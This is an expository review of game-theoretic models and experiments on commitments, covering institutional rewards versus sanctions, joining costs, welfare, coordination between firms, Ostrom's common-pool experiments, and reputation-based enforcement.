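With a budget of u = 2, the institution can spend at most half on joining. If it spends three quarters, only 0.5 remains for punishing violations. The population then consists of false committers almost 90 per cent of the time, and cooperation falls to about 7 per cent. An institution with a budget of 1 or less can't spare anything for joining. One with a larger budget should fund compliance first and spend what is left on joining. It gains most from doing so when it relies on sanctions and joining is expensive. Ogbo and colleagues find a similar need to pay for joining in coordination games.

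### Why occasional mistakes help

Conditional and unconditional cooperators earn the same when everyone joins, so conditional cooperation is not evolutionarily stable. Neither threshold reflects this. A single unconditional cooperator among 99 conditional ones has a 1 in 100 chance of taking over the population by luck.

Drift towards unconditional cooperation matters because non-joining defectors can exploit unconditional cooperators. With a sanction of 2 and a joining cost of 1, nearly three quarters of these defectors' takeovers begin with such drift, and with a reward of 2, almost all do.

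Han finds that mistakes about joining break the tie between conditional and unconditional cooperators. If each agent makes the wrong joining decision 5 per cent of the time, two agents who both mean to join fail to form a commitment in almost 10 per cent of their games. In those games a conditional cooperator defects, and an unconditional one loses by cooperating with it. A single unconditional cooperator in a population of conditional ones therefore earns about 0.1 less per game than they do, and its chance of taking over falls from 1 in 100 to about 0.6 in 100. The chance that a single conditional cooperator takes over a population of unconditional ones rises to about 1.6 in 100.

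With such mistakes, conditional cooperation is evolutionarily stable if the two earlier conditions hold: u > 1, and the joining cost is below 2(u + 1) under a reward or 2 under a sanction. Non-joiners sometimes join by accident, but they still enter fewer commitments than joiners, and so gain less from them, as long as agents get the decision right more often than not. Mistakes also cause defection, because conditional cooperators defect on each other whenever a commitment fails to form. Mistakes can therefore raise cooperation overall only if they are rare.

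### What the rewards cost

Han's comparison gives the two policies the same amount per recipient, but their total spending can differ greatly. If all 100 agents comply, a reward of 2 costs the institution 200 a round, while a sanction costs nothing because nobody incurs it. At a joining cost of 1, universal compliance is worth 0.5 to each agent before the reward, or 50 in total, so the institution would pay out four times what the cooperation produces. It could raise the money by taxing all 100 agents, including any non-joiners, but the sanction policy is assumed to lack the power to charge non-joiners.

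Han acknowledges that the cost matters. Han, Duong and Perc later list institutions that enforce commitments among the mechanisms whose costs still have to be counted (*Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, 2024).

Duong and Han (2021), in *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*, study the cost in a simpler setting without commitments. Agents either cooperate or defect, and the institution spends θ on rewarding each cooperator or θ on punishing each defector. To have cooperation at least a fraction ω of the time, the institution needs

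$$\theta\ge\frac{1}{(N-1)\beta}\ln\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}+c+\frac{b}{N-1}$$

where cooperating costs c and gives the other agent b. With b = 2, c = 1, N = 100 and β = 0.1, this comes to 1.24 for 90 per cent cooperation and 1.48 for 99 per cent. These amounts are the same for rewards and sanctions, but the number of recipients differs. Duong and Han prove that, when payoffs influence imitation weakly enough, rewards cost less in total if the institution wants cooperation less than half the time, and sanctions cost less if it wants more.

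Their total covers only the periods when cooperators and defectors are both present. Including the far longer periods when everyone cooperates or everyone defects widens the gap. At 90 per cent cooperation, the reward would cost an average of about 112 a round and the sanction about 12.

Chen, Sasaki and colleagues point out in *First carrot, then stick* (2015) that rewarding many cooperators or penalising many defectors is very expensive or spreads a limited budget too thinly. An institution can avoid both problems by rewarding cooperators while they are rare and switching to penalising defectors once cooperators are common.

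This evidence weakens the case for rewards in Han's model but doesn't overturn it. Defectors in Duong and Han's model can't escape a fine, while those in Han's model can avoid one by not joining. When the joining cost is above 2, a sanction on violators can't hold off defectors who don't join, however much the institution spends. When the joining cost is well below 2, a sanction achieves somewhat less cooperation for far less money, and an institution might reasonably prefer it.

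### Cooperation and welfare

A policy can also increase cooperation while making the population worse off. Han, Duong and Perc measure social welfare as the total payoff of all agents minus what the institution spends. In their model, which again has no commitments, the institution spends θ/a to raise a cooperator's payoff by θ and θ/b to lower a defector's payoff by θ, where a and b measure how efficient each kind of spending is.

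If a = 1, a reward moves money from the institution to an agent and leaves total welfare unchanged. A sanction costs both the institution and the defector. Suppose half the population cooperates and half defects, the reward or sanction is 1.2, and both efficiencies equal 1. Cooperation produces an average of 0.5 per agent. Average welfare stays at 0.5 under the reward but falls to −0.7 under the sanction, because each defector accounts for a loss of 2.4.

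In simulations with 50 agents, Han and colleagues found that rewards gave positive welfare over a much wider range of values than sanctions, which did so only if they took more than 2 from a defector for each unit spent. Welfare was often highest at less than full cooperation. With an inefficient reward (a = 0.7), it peaked at an incentive of about 1.2, which produced cooperation about half the time. With a very efficient sanction (b = 3), it peaked at about 1.6, with about 80 per cent cooperation. When agents rewarded or punished each other without an institution, punishment usually produced more cooperation and reward more welfare.

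These losses matter less when there are fewer defectors left to punish. With 100 agents and a sanction of about 1.5, cooperation prevails 99 per cent of the time, and average welfare is about 0.96 even if the sanction is inefficient (b = 1).

Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, prove that when rewards and sanctions are equally efficient, rewards give higher welfare for an incentive of any size, as long as the efficiency exceeds a threshold. For 100 agents, that threshold is a payoff change of only about 0.09 per unit spent. They also prove that the best amount to spend on rewarding each cooperator is either zero or close to the amount that makes cooperating and defecting equally profitable. For sanctions, the best amount was usually zero in their calculations, and they needed a benefit 25 times the cost of cooperating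 to show an exception.

These results depend on how Nguyen and colleagues add up welfare. Like Duong and Han, they count only the periods when cooperators and defectors are both present. That leaves out populations in which everyone cooperates, where the institution would spend nothing on sanctions but the most on rewards. This method also favours incentives that keep both behaviours present for longer, because more rounds then count towards the total. Both behaviours persist longest when they are equally profitable, which happens close to the recommended incentive. Yet at that incentive the population cooperates only half the time in the long run. An institution that cares about average welfare over time could do better with a different amount.

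### Commitments that allow withdrawal

In Han's model, agents who decline a commitment still have to play. Song and Han add a third action, leaving the game, which gives both agents a payoff σ between 0 and 1. Leaving is better than mutual defection and worse than mutual cooperation. Each agent that enters a commitment pays the full ε, whereas Han's agents each pay half.

Since agents who can leave mostly do so, Song and Han introduce a reward of u and compare two rules for earning it. Under the strict rule, agents commit to cooperate, and the institution rewards only those who then cooperate. Under the flexible rule, they commit not to defect, so an agent that joins and then leaves also earns the reward.

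With 100 agents, β = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, a strict reward of around 0.75 was enough to shift a population from mostly defection to mostly cooperation, even when joining substantially reduced an agent's payoff. The option to leave probably explains why this is below the reward of 1 that conditional cooperators need to beat false committers directly. Two false committers earn −ε each, while agents who stay out of commitments and leave earn σ, so leaving helps to drive out false committers.

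The flexible rule rewards a safer way of complying. An agent that joins and then leaves earns σ − ε + u whatever its partner does, so nobody can exploit it. It is risk dominant over false committers however small the reward is, because

$$2(\sigma-\varepsilon+u)>(\sigma-\varepsilon)-\varepsilon$$

holds whenever σ + 2u is positive. An agent that joins and cooperates still needs a reward above 1. With small rewards and moderate joining costs, Song and Han accordingly found populations dominated by leaving. The value of leaving also had opposite effects under the two rules. A higher σ reduced false commitment under the strict rule and left cooperation high, while under the flexible rule it replaced cooperators with agents who joined, collected the reward and left.

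The strict rule produced more cooperation, but the flexible rule sometimes produced more welfare. At a joining cost of 0.1, the flexible rule did better over a wide range of σ when the reward was 0.5 or less. With larger rewards, it did better only when leaving was very profitable. Raising the joining cost to 0.2 shifted the advantage towards the strict rule.

Song and Han leave the reward out of welfare because it costs the institution as much as the agent gains. An agent therefore contributes 1 − ε to welfare in a population of committed cooperators, and σ − ε, which is always less, in a population that commits and then leaves. The flexible rule is a second best for institutions that can't afford to secure cooperation. If σ, the payoff from leaving, exceeds 1 − ε, the population would do better to leave without committing.

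Optional participation can also make sanctions more effective. Sasaki (2013), in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation*, considers public goods games in which penalties are large enough to sustain cooperation but too small to start it among defectors. If agents can opt out of the game, the same penalties eventually lead to cooperation from any starting point. This is consistent with Han's result, because agents that opt out of Sasaki's game can no longer exploit anyone, while Han's non-joiners escape the sanction and can still defect on a cooperator.

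### Playing with neighbours

All these models let any agent meet any other. Flores and Han (2024), in *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives*, instead place 10,000 agents on a square grid. Each agent plays public goods games in five groups of five, one centred on itself and one on each of its four neighbours. Agents copy only their neighbours. On a grid, cooperators can survive by clustering, because they then mostly benefit one another.

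The agents use the same eight strategies, but a commitment forms in a group if at least τ of the five members join. Members who don't join still share the public good. The simulations start with equal numbers of agents using each strategy and run for 100,000 rounds of updating.

The institution also has a different budget, a fixed 5δ per group, which it divides equally among the group's compliers as a reward or among its violators as a sanction. With δ = 0.19, a lone violator loses 0.95, while five violators lose 0.19 each. At a multiplication factor of r = 3.6, contributing 1 to the pot costs an agent 1 − 3.6/5 = 0.28 after its own share of the return. The sanction therefore exceeds what a violator saves only if the group has three or fewer violators. Rewards instead exceed the cost of contributing when few agents comply. A lone complier receives 0.95, while five compliers receive 0.19 each.

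Without incentives, commitments made little difference except at τ = 3. At lower thresholds only non-joiners survived, and at higher ones only joiners did, so in both cases the game reduced to ordinary cooperation against defection. At τ = 3, conditional cooperators coexisted with non-joiners that defect if a commitment forms and cooperate if it doesn't. Each could invade the other's clusters, and both did better against defectors than unconditional cooperators do when the public good is not very productive.

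Sanctions helped when the threshold was at least 2. Cooperation was most widespread when four or five members had to join and the sanction was strong. High thresholds favoured joiners, so most of the remaining defectors were false committers, whom the institution could punish. At low thresholds, defectors stayed outside and escaped punishment. But when the sanction was weak, intermediate thresholds sustained some cooperation in less productive games than high thresholds did.

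When all five members had to join, some cooperation survived even at r = 1.1, where contributing barely benefits the group. The same cycle sustains some cooperation in Han's model at low budgets. False committers invade conditional cooperators, non-joining defectors invade false committers because non-joiners avoid the sanction, and conditional cooperators invade non-joiners by clustering. A strong enough sanction eliminates false committers and leaves only conditional cooperators. If the sanction is too weak, non-joiners replace false committers too slowly, and defection prevails.

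Rewards worked about equally well at every threshold because they made joining worthwhile even where non-joiners would otherwise have had the advantage, so they clearly outperformed sanctions at low thresholds. At high thresholds the two performed similarly, and sanctions did better at τ = 4.

Small rewards could still fail when the public good became more productive. With τ = 2 and δ = 0.1, only joiners survived when r was below 4. Above that value, the public good was productive enough for cooperators who hadn't joined to survive without the reward, and they displaced the joiners. The institution then had nobody to reward, and cooperation fell at first. At r = 4.1, a larger reward brought the joiners back.

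## Commitments to coordinate when the roles pay differently

In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents who want an agreement know that it must require both of them to cooperate. Two firms in the same market can face a harder problem if they would do better by choosing different technologies, but one technology is more profitable than the other. Their agreement has to settle which firm gets the more profitable technology and what the other firm receives in return.

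### Two firms and two technologies

Ogbo and colleagues study a game in which each firm adopts either a high-profit technology, H, or a low-profit one, L. The technologies bring benefits of b_H and b_L and cost c_H and c_L. A firm that is alone in using its technology gets the full benefit. If both firms choose the same one, each gets only a fraction α of the benefit, so a low α means fierce competition. The payoffs to the firm choosing the row are:

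| | Other adopts H | Other adopts L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Adopt H** | a = αb_H − c_H | b = b_H − c_H |
| **Adopt L** | c = b_L − c_L | d = αb_L − c_L |

The two versions compared both have α = 0.5, costs of 1 and b_L = 2, but b_H is 6 in Game 1 and 3 in Game 2.

| Own choice | Other's choice | Game 1 | Game 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H | H | 2 | 0.5 |
| H | L | 5 | 2 |
| L | H | 1 | 1 |
| L | L | 0 | 0 |

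In both games, the firms earn the most in total by choosing different technologies. Their total is then 6 in Game 1 and 3 in Game 2, compared with 4 and 1 if both adopt H.

But H is dominant in Game 1, since it earns 2 instead of 1 against H and 5 instead of 0 against L. Both firms therefore adopt it without an agreement. Only Game 2 is an anti-coordination game, in which each firm's best reply is to do the opposite of the other. It has two equilibria in which the firms adopt different technologies, and each firm prefers the one where it gets H. If the firms can't settle on either equilibrium and randomise instead, each adopts H with probability 0.8 and expects to earn 0.8.

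The level of competition helps determine which kind of game the firms play. With these costs and b_L = 2, H is dominant whenever αb_H exceeds 2, which requires α above 1/3 in Game 1 and above 2/3 in Game 2.

A one-sided commitment can settle Game 2. If one firm visibly commits to H, the other prefers L, and the committed firm earns 2. But both firms want to be the one that commits, so they race to commit first, for the same reason as the drivers in chicken. In Game 1, committing to H changes nothing, and a firm that commits to L earns 1 when it could have earned 2.

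### Paying the firm with the worse role

In Ogbo and colleagues' model, firms that join a commitment agree to adopt different technologies. The firm with H then compensates the firm with L so that both earn the same. They split a joining cost of ε = 1, so each earns

$$\frac{b+c-\varepsilon}{2}$$

which is 2.5 in Game 1 and 1 in Game 2. In each game that is 0.5 more than they would earn if both adopted H. The compensation is half the difference between the two roles, (b − c)/2, or 2 in Game 1 and 0.5 in Game 2. Because the roles end up paying the same, honest partners have no reason to argue about who takes which.

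Other payments would also leave both firms better off than if both had adopted H. In Game 1, the firm with L gains if it receives more than 1.5, and the firm with H gains if it pays less than 2.5. In Game 2, both gain from any payment between 0 and 1. An equal split is the midpoint of each range, but firms with different bargaining power might settle elsewhere.

### When one firm proposes the terms

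*Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020) examines the same game without an institution. As in the earlier compensation models, the proposer alone pays ε, and a partner that breaks the agreement owes the proposer a penalty. Here the proposer either keeps H and pays the partner to adopt L, or takes L and asks the partner for compensation. If the partner declines, the proposer adopts H instead of refusing to play.

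They call an agreement fair if both firms earn (b + c − ε)/2. Since the proposer has already paid ε, the fair compensation depends on who proposed:

| Proposer's role | Fair compensation | Game 1, ε = 1 | Game 2, ε = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps H and pays | (b − c − ε)/2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Takes L and receives | (b − c + ε)/2 | 2.5 | 1 |

With fair terms, a single condition makes proposers risk dominant over firms that decline and adopt H. The same condition covers firms that accept proposals but adopt H when nobody has made one:

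$$\frac{b+c-\varepsilon}{2}>a, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon<b+c-2a$$

The limit on ε is 2 in both games. It falls as α rises, because firms lose less by adopting the same technology, and reaches zero at α = 2/3 in Game 1 and 5/6 in Game 2. Commitments can therefore help most in highly competitive markets.

Ogbo, Elgarig and Han find that the division of the gain matters even more than the level of competition. Proposers that are too generous lose out to firms that accept without proposing, and the margin is small. In Game 1, a proposer is no longer risk dominant over these firms if it keeps H and pays more than 1.75, or if it takes L and receives less than 2.25. The fair amounts are only 0.25 inside these limits, and the margin is the same in Game 2.

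A proposer in the model can offer as little as it likes, because the accepting firms agree to any terms. A firm that considered its alternatives would refuse an offer of less than 1 for taking L in Game 1, since it could earn 2 by adopting H.

False committers do little harm here. They break an agreement by adopting the same technology as the proposer, which also lowers their own payoff. A penalty above 0.25 makes proposers risk dominant over them in either game. No firm in this model takes the high role and then keeps the compensation, although that would be far more profitable.

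### Larger markets

In a market with N firms, the agreement must also put the right number of firms in each role. Ogbo, Elgarig and Han let μ be the number of firms that can adopt H before competition reduces their benefit. If k firms adopt H and k is greater than μ, each gets only αμ/k of its full benefit. If k is less than μ, too many firms have adopted L, and each L adopter gets α(N − μ)/(N − k) of its full benefit.

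The group earns most when exactly μ firms adopt H. If the firms share the proceeds equally, each earns

$$\frac{\mu(b_H-c_H)+(N-\mu)(b_L-c_L)}{N}$$

before the cost of arranging the agreement. With Game 2's costs and benefits, five firms and μ = 2, this comes to 1.4 each. If all five adopted H under competition as strong as in the two-firm game, each would earn 0.2. Equal sharing again removes any conflict over who takes which role.

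Commitments improved coordination and welfare most at intermediate values of μ, where the market needs a mix of technologies. Firms are also least likely to reach the right mix by chance at these values. If five firms choose independently, the probability that exactly the right number adopt H is at most 35 per cent when two or three should adopt it, and at most 41 per cent when one or four should. The firms need no agreement when all five should adopt H.

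These group results leave out false committers, so they show what a fair agreement is worth if those who accept it carry it out, but not what enforcement it would need.

### Keeping the compensation

The 2025 model adds the missing form of cheating, in which a player joins the commitment but doesn't coordinate. That player keeps its default technology, the one it adopts when no commitment forms. The model uses the same eight-strategy method as Han's model of institutions.

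If that default is H, the firm takes the high role and keeps the money it owes. Against an honest partner, it earns b − ε/2, which is 4.5 in Game 1 and 1.5 in Game 2. (One line of the paper adds ε/2 instead of subtracting it, but the firm still pays its share of the joining cost, and the paper's other payoff terms subtract it.)

A joiner whose default is L is harder to detect. With an honest partner, it adopts L and accepts compensation, as an honest firm would, so the institution treats it as compliant. Its unwillingness to coordinate causes a loss only when it meets another firm of the same kind and both adopt L.

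The institution can pay u to firms that comply or take u from those that don't. Comparing an honest joiner with one that takes H and withholds compensation shows how large u must be.

- If the partner is honest, withholding compensation gains (b − c)/2, which is exactly the amount withheld. This is 2 in Game 1 and 0.5 in Game 2.
- If the partner also insists on H and pays nothing, an honest firm takes L and earns c − ε/2. A firm that adopts H as well earns a − ε/2. Cheating therefore gains a − c, which is 1 in Game 1 and −0.5 in Game 2.

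A reward above 2 removes the temptation to cheat an honest partner in Game 1, and a reward above 0.5 does so in Game 2. For honest joiners to be risk dominant, the reward only has to exceed the average of the two gains from cheating, which is 1.5 in Game 1 and 0 in Game 2. The thresholds are the same for a sanction, as in Han's model.

Ogbo and colleagues found that with a budget of u = 1, coordination stayed low in Game 1 however the institution divided the money. The payoffs don't support their description of Game 1 as a setting where incentives to coordinate are already strong and paying firms to join therefore adds little, since an honest agreement gains each firm 0.5 in both games. Keeping the compensation, however, gains four times as much in Game 1 as in Game 2, and a budget of 1 is too small to stop firms from doing so.

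The model's long-run behaviour fits this explanation. The table gives the share of time that all firms join and coordinate when there are 100 firms, β = 0.1 and the whole budget is spent on compliance.

| | Reward of 1 | Sanction of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Game 1 | 19% | 15% |
| Game 2 | 96% | 62% |

Raising the reward in Game 1 to 2.5, just above the temptation of 2, increases coordination from 19 to about 85 per cent. This suggests that the original reward gave firms too little reason to coordinate.

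### Reward or sanction, and how to split the budget

Ogbo and colleagues conclude that rewards consistently produce more coordination than sanctions. That holds in both games when the institution spends nothing on joining, but their results are mixed when it spends part of its budget on joining. In Game 1, sanctions usually did better when that share (γ) was moderate, leading by about 7.5 percentage points with a budget of 0.9 and a share of 0.3. In Game 2, rewards led by 31 points with a budget of 1 and a share of 0.1, but sanctions led by 11 points with a budget of 0.9 and a share of 0.6.

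The reward's lead in Game 2 comes largely from what joiners do when no commitment forms. Some honest joiners then adopt H and others adopt L. While everybody joins, both kinds earn the same, so either can spread by chance. But when a joiner that falls back on L meets an outsider that adopts H, the outsider earns 2 and the joiner earns 1. These joiners are risk dominant over such outsiders under a reward if

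$$(1+u)+1>2+0.5, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u>0.5$$

A sanction leaves the joiners' total at 2, which is below 2.5, so no sanction is large enough to protect them.

Paying firms to join fixes this weakness. Since every willing firm receives γu, the condition under a sanction becomes 2 + 2γu > 2.5. With a budget of 1, this requires γ to be above 0.25. But once γ passes 0.5, the remaining sanction is smaller than the 0.5 that a firm gains by cheating an honest partner. Ogbo and colleagues found that coordination under sanctions peaked when γ was about 0.6 and then fell sharply.

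Under rewards, coordination in Game 2 stayed close to its maximum until the share spent on joining passed 0.9. It isn't clear why this share can go so much higher under rewards than under the other policy before coordination falls. The two policies deter cheating equally well for any given split, and at γ = 1 they are identical because nothing is left for compliance.

In Game 1, the best reward policy at a budget of 1 spends nothing on joining. Coordination fell steadily as γ, the share of the budget spent on joining, increased, and it approached zero when most of the money went to joining. Under sanctions, coordination rose slightly until γ reached about 0.2 and then declined. Honest joiners are risk dominant over firms that keep the compensation only if (1 − γ)u > 1.5, where u is the budget, so an institution can meet this condition and also fund joining only if its budget is above 1.5.

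Neither policy can deter cheating in Game 1 at this budget, so the population cycles from honest joiners to cheaters to outsiders and back, as Han's does at low budgets. Sanctions again help outsiders displace the cheaters. Joining payments slow that step because cheaters receive them too, and under a reward policy nothing offsets that income. This probably explains why sanctions do better in Game 1 when the institution spends part of its budget on joining.

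Weaker competition (higher α) makes enforcement harder. In Game 1, the incentive needed for risk dominance over cheaters is 3α, so a budget of 1 is enough only if α is below 1/3. In Game 2, Ogbo and colleagues found that coordination under sanctions dropped sharply once α passed 0.4, while rewards kept coordination high until α reached about 0.7. The advantage of rewards in highly competitive markets grew when firms responded more strongly to payoff differences.

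The objection about cost also applies here, because in Game 2 the institution pays each complying firm 1 to secure an agreement that earns the firm an extra 0.5.

### When agents only need assurance

In the stag hunt, both agents prefer the same outcome and both roles have the same payoff, so neither agent needs compensation to agree, and a visible promise by one hunter can be enough. The table compares the stag hunt with the other games by what a joiner gains from breaking a commitment. The last column is also the reward or sanction needed to make honest joiners risk dominant over false committers.

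| Game | Gain if the partner complies | Gain if the partner also breaks it | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Game 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Game 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The stag hunt needs as large an incentive as the prisoner's dilemma by this measure, but for a different reason. A hunter who trusts its partner loses 1 by going for a hare. It breaks the commitment only if it fears that its partner will break it too, so anything that removes this fear can replace the incentive. In Game 1, trust makes cheating more tempting, because cheating is most profitable against an honest partner.

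The advice about splitting the budget doesn't carry over directly either. Two hunters who commit to the stag share the cost of arranging the commitment, ε, and earn 4 − ε/2 each, while a hunter who stays outside earns 3 from a hare. Joining is therefore worthwhile without payment as long as ε is below 2. An institution that relies on sanctions would have to pay hunters to join only if ε were above 2.

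Many real problems combine a need for assurance with a temptation to free-ride. Dartmouth's *For Cooperation That Lasts, Reward Beats Punishment* (2026) describes a study of efforts that succeed only if enough people contribute, such as vaccination. It found that rewarding people who consistently cooperate sustains cooperation better than punishing defectors. Vaccination also creates a temptation to free-ride, because people whose neighbours are vaccinated are protected anyway and may prefer to leave the effort to others. A stag hunt lacks this temptation, since each hunter does best by cooperating when the others do.

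*Stand by Me* (Brandts, Cooper and colleagues, 2016) studied a problem closer to the stag hunt. Groups had become stuck at a low level of effort, although everyone would have gained if all had worked harder. In some groups, the more able members could help the others. Groups were no more likely to escape low effort when these members decided in each round whether to help, but they escaped more often when these members had to commit to helping for an extended period.

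## Promises, reputation and program code in place of an enforcer

An institution can deter false committers only if it notices a breach and can penalize the offender. Treaties between states usually lack such an institution, and so does a promise to meet someone for coffee. People may still keep their word because they dislike breaking it or because others would find out if they did. Some agreements can also be written as computer programs that carry out the terms without a court.

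### Agreements with and without fines

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, compared agreements alone, sanctions alone, and the two together. Their experiments used a common-pool resource, such as a fishing ground, where whatever one person takes is no longer there for the others.

Eight people each divided a stock of tokens between a safe investment and the shared resource, which returned less per token as the group put more into it. The group gained most if it invested 36 tokens in the resource, or 4.5 each on average. But in equilibrium each person invests 8, and the group then gets only about 40 per cent of the maximum gain. (The gain is what people earn beyond the return on the safe investment.)

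Some groups had 10 tokens per person and others had 25. The larger endowment makes cheating more profitable. If seven people invest 4.5 tokens each, the eighth can nearly double their gain by investing 10, or multiply it by about two and a half by investing 20.

After ten rounds without communication, some groups met face to face before each further round and agreed how much to invest. They then made their decisions in private. Afterwards they learned only the group's total, so they could tell that someone had cheated but not who. Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, gives these results for groups with 25 tokens per person:

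| Condition | Share of maximum gain | Broken agreements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No discussion, no fines | −3% | – |
| Fines only | 39% before the cost of fining | – |
| Discussion before every round | 62% | 13% |
| One discussion, then fines | 85% before the cost of fining, 69% after | – |
| Group agreed on its own fines (4 groups) | 93% | 4% |
| Group could not agree (2 groups) | 56% | 42% |

With 10 tokens per person, discussion raised the gain from 37 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, and people broke their agreements in only 19 of 368 decisions. The higher rate of cheating with 25 tokens suggests that most people dislike breaking a promise, but that a large enough temptation can outweigh this. In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, someone who minds breaking a promise more than losing 1 will keep it, just as they would if they faced a fine of more than 1.

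People also scolded cheats they could not identify. Complaints such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" often brought the cheats back to the agreed level.

To fine someone between 10 and 80 cents, people had to pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents. They fined each other often, especially when the fee was low, although standard theory predicts that nobody will pay, for the same reason that nobody paid for a fine in the two-stage prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Most fines went to people who had invested too much, but some looked like revenge by people who had been fined themselves. When there was no discussion, the fees and fines cancelled out the gains from better behaviour.

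The 93 per cent for groups that chose their own fines is high, but it comes from only four groups. These groups had also managed to agree, so they may have been more cooperative to begin with. The other groups give weaker support for adding fines to an agreement, since those with one discussion and fines gained 69 per cent and those with repeated discussion alone gained 62 per cent. A later experiment, *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found that letting people punish each other increased neither cooperation nor the yield from a shared resource, whether or not they could also make informal agreements. The agreements were significantly more effective.

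Outside the laboratory, agreements that users enforce themselves can outperform official management. Ostrom cites a comparison of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal, where farmers who ran their own crude systems of mud, rock and timber got higher yields than farmers on modern systems run by national agencies. These farmers monitor one another and punish people who break the rules, rather than relying on promises alone.

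### Talking and promising

Across 45 estimates from experiments on social dilemmas, communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations (d), so an average participant who could communicate cooperated more than about 84 per cent of those who couldn't. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion but 0.46 for written messages, and it was stronger in larger groups. *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, a meta-analysis of 187 estimates, found effects of 0.51 for rewards and 0.70 for punishments. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments, but a conversation seems to help at least as much as a typical incentive.

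Conversation can increase cooperation even when nobody makes a promise. *Communication, Commitment, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland, 1994) contrasts two explanations. Discussion may make people feel part of a group and care more about its welfare, or it may lead them to commit to cooperating.

Contact alone seems to increase cooperation somewhat. In a public goods game with 216 villagers in northern Namibia, groups that talked about an unrelated topic before learning about the game cooperated more than groups that didn't talk, but less than groups that could discuss the game. Discussing the game lets people work out the best plan as well as promise to follow it, so promises alone don't explain the remaining difference.

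Another public goods experiment came closer to isolating the effect of promises. People could first announce how much they would contribute, and in some versions they could then add a promise. The instructions said that promises were not binding, but the option to make them still increased cooperation when there were no sanctions. When people could only make announcements, some groups had members who exploited this by sending false signals, and these groups cooperated even less than the least cooperative groups without communication.

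How much a promise helps also depends on how firmly it commits people. In two experiments reported in *The Effects of Communication and Commitment in a Public-Goods Social Dilemma* (Chen and Komorita, 1994), people made pledges before deciding how much to contribute. Pledges increased cooperation, but how much depended on the degree of commitment they required. Chen and Komorita explain this as a two-stage dilemma, in which pledges help people predict each other's behaviour only if the pledges require some commitment.

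A stronger commitment isn't necessarily better. A fully binding pledge that doesn't depend on the others' pledges is one-sided, so it fails here for the same reason as in the prisoner's dilemma. A weaker pledge is easier to make, but the others learn less from it.

### Judging only those who made a commitment

When people change partners often, they cannot rely on talking to each new partner to learn whether that person keeps promises, but they may know how the partner has treated others. In *Words are not Wind*, Krellner and Han (2025) model a population in which only this knowledge enforces commitments.

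In each round, two agents drawn at random from a population of 100 may make a joint commitment to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. It takes effect only if both are willing. Cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives its partner b, and each agent that enters a commitment pays the full joining cost ε. An agent's strategy combines a rule for joining with a rule for acting:

| | Always defects | Cooperates only within a commitment | Always cooperates |
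| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Never joins** | Non-joining defector | Non-joining defector | Non-joining cooperator |
| **Joins if it trusts the partner** | Cautious false committer | Cautious complier | Cautious cooperator |
| **Always joins** | Trusting false committer | Trusting complier | Trusting cooperator |

Every agent observes every game and forms its own opinion of both players. When a commitment is in place, a player that cooperates earns a good opinion and one that defects earns a bad one. If no commitment has formed, opinions don't change, whatever the players do. All agents start out trusted. Each observer has a small chance m of mistaking cooperation for defection or the reverse, but always knows whether there was a commitment.

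Observers who ignore what happens outside commitments avoid a problem in other models of reputation. Suppose Ann believes that Bob is a cheat and defects when she meets him. If observers condemn every defection, Ann loses her good reputation for protecting herself. Another rule excuses defection against agents with a bad reputation, but observers can disagree about who has one. Carol may think well of Bob because she misperceived one of his games, so she will condemn Ann. With joint commitments, Ann can decline Bob's offer, and Carol has no reason to judge her.

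Observers judge two agents only after both have agreed to commit. Krellner and Han argue that if observers judged agents who had committed alone, their partners could escape judgement by never committing, and there would be little reason to commit. And if refusing an offer counted against an agent, a known cheat could pressure others by offering to commit.

### When reputation sustains cooperation

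After an agent complies, a share 1 − m of observers trust it. After it breaks a commitment, only a share m do. Two cautious compliers therefore form a commitment with probability (1 − m)², while a cautious complier and a cautious false committer do so with probability m(1 − m). This gives the following average payoffs:

| Payoff to | Meeting a cautious complier | Meeting a cautious false committer |
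| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cautious complier** | (1 − m)²(b − 1 − ε) | −m(1 − m)(1 + ε) |
| **Cautious false committer** | m(1 − m)(b − ε) | −m²ε |

If observers make no mistakes, cautious compliers earn more as long as b − 1 > ε, so the gain from mutual cooperation has to exceed the joining cost. With mistakes, they are risk dominant over cautious false committers if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{(1-m)(b-1-2bm)}{1-2m}$$

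for m below one half. With b = 2, as in the prisoner's dilemma used so far, ε must be below 0.97 if observers are wrong 1 per cent of the time, below 0.84 if they are wrong 5 per cent of the time, and below 0.27 at 20 per cent. At 25 per cent, even a free commitment is too expensive.

Krellner and Han started their simulations with a population of non-joining defectors. With an error rate of 1 per cent, agents cooperated more than 70 per cent of the time for almost all combinations of b and ε that satisfied b − 1 > ε. Without errors, they cooperated close to 90 per cent of the time. Cooperation was lower when agents responded only weakly to payoffs or rarely tried new strategies.

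Cautious compliers were the most common type at a benefit of 5.5 and a joining cost of 1, but they never took over permanently. When almost everyone is honest, caution is a slight disadvantage, because a cautious agent sometimes refuses an honest partner by mistake. A single trusting complier has a 3.5 per cent chance of taking over a population of cautious ones, compared with 1 per cent from chance alone. Once everyone is trusting, a single cautious false committer has an 87 per cent chance of taking over. Cautious compliers can then spread among the false committers, and the cycle starts again. The types coexisted in most of the simulations, because new strategies appeared before one type could replace all the others.

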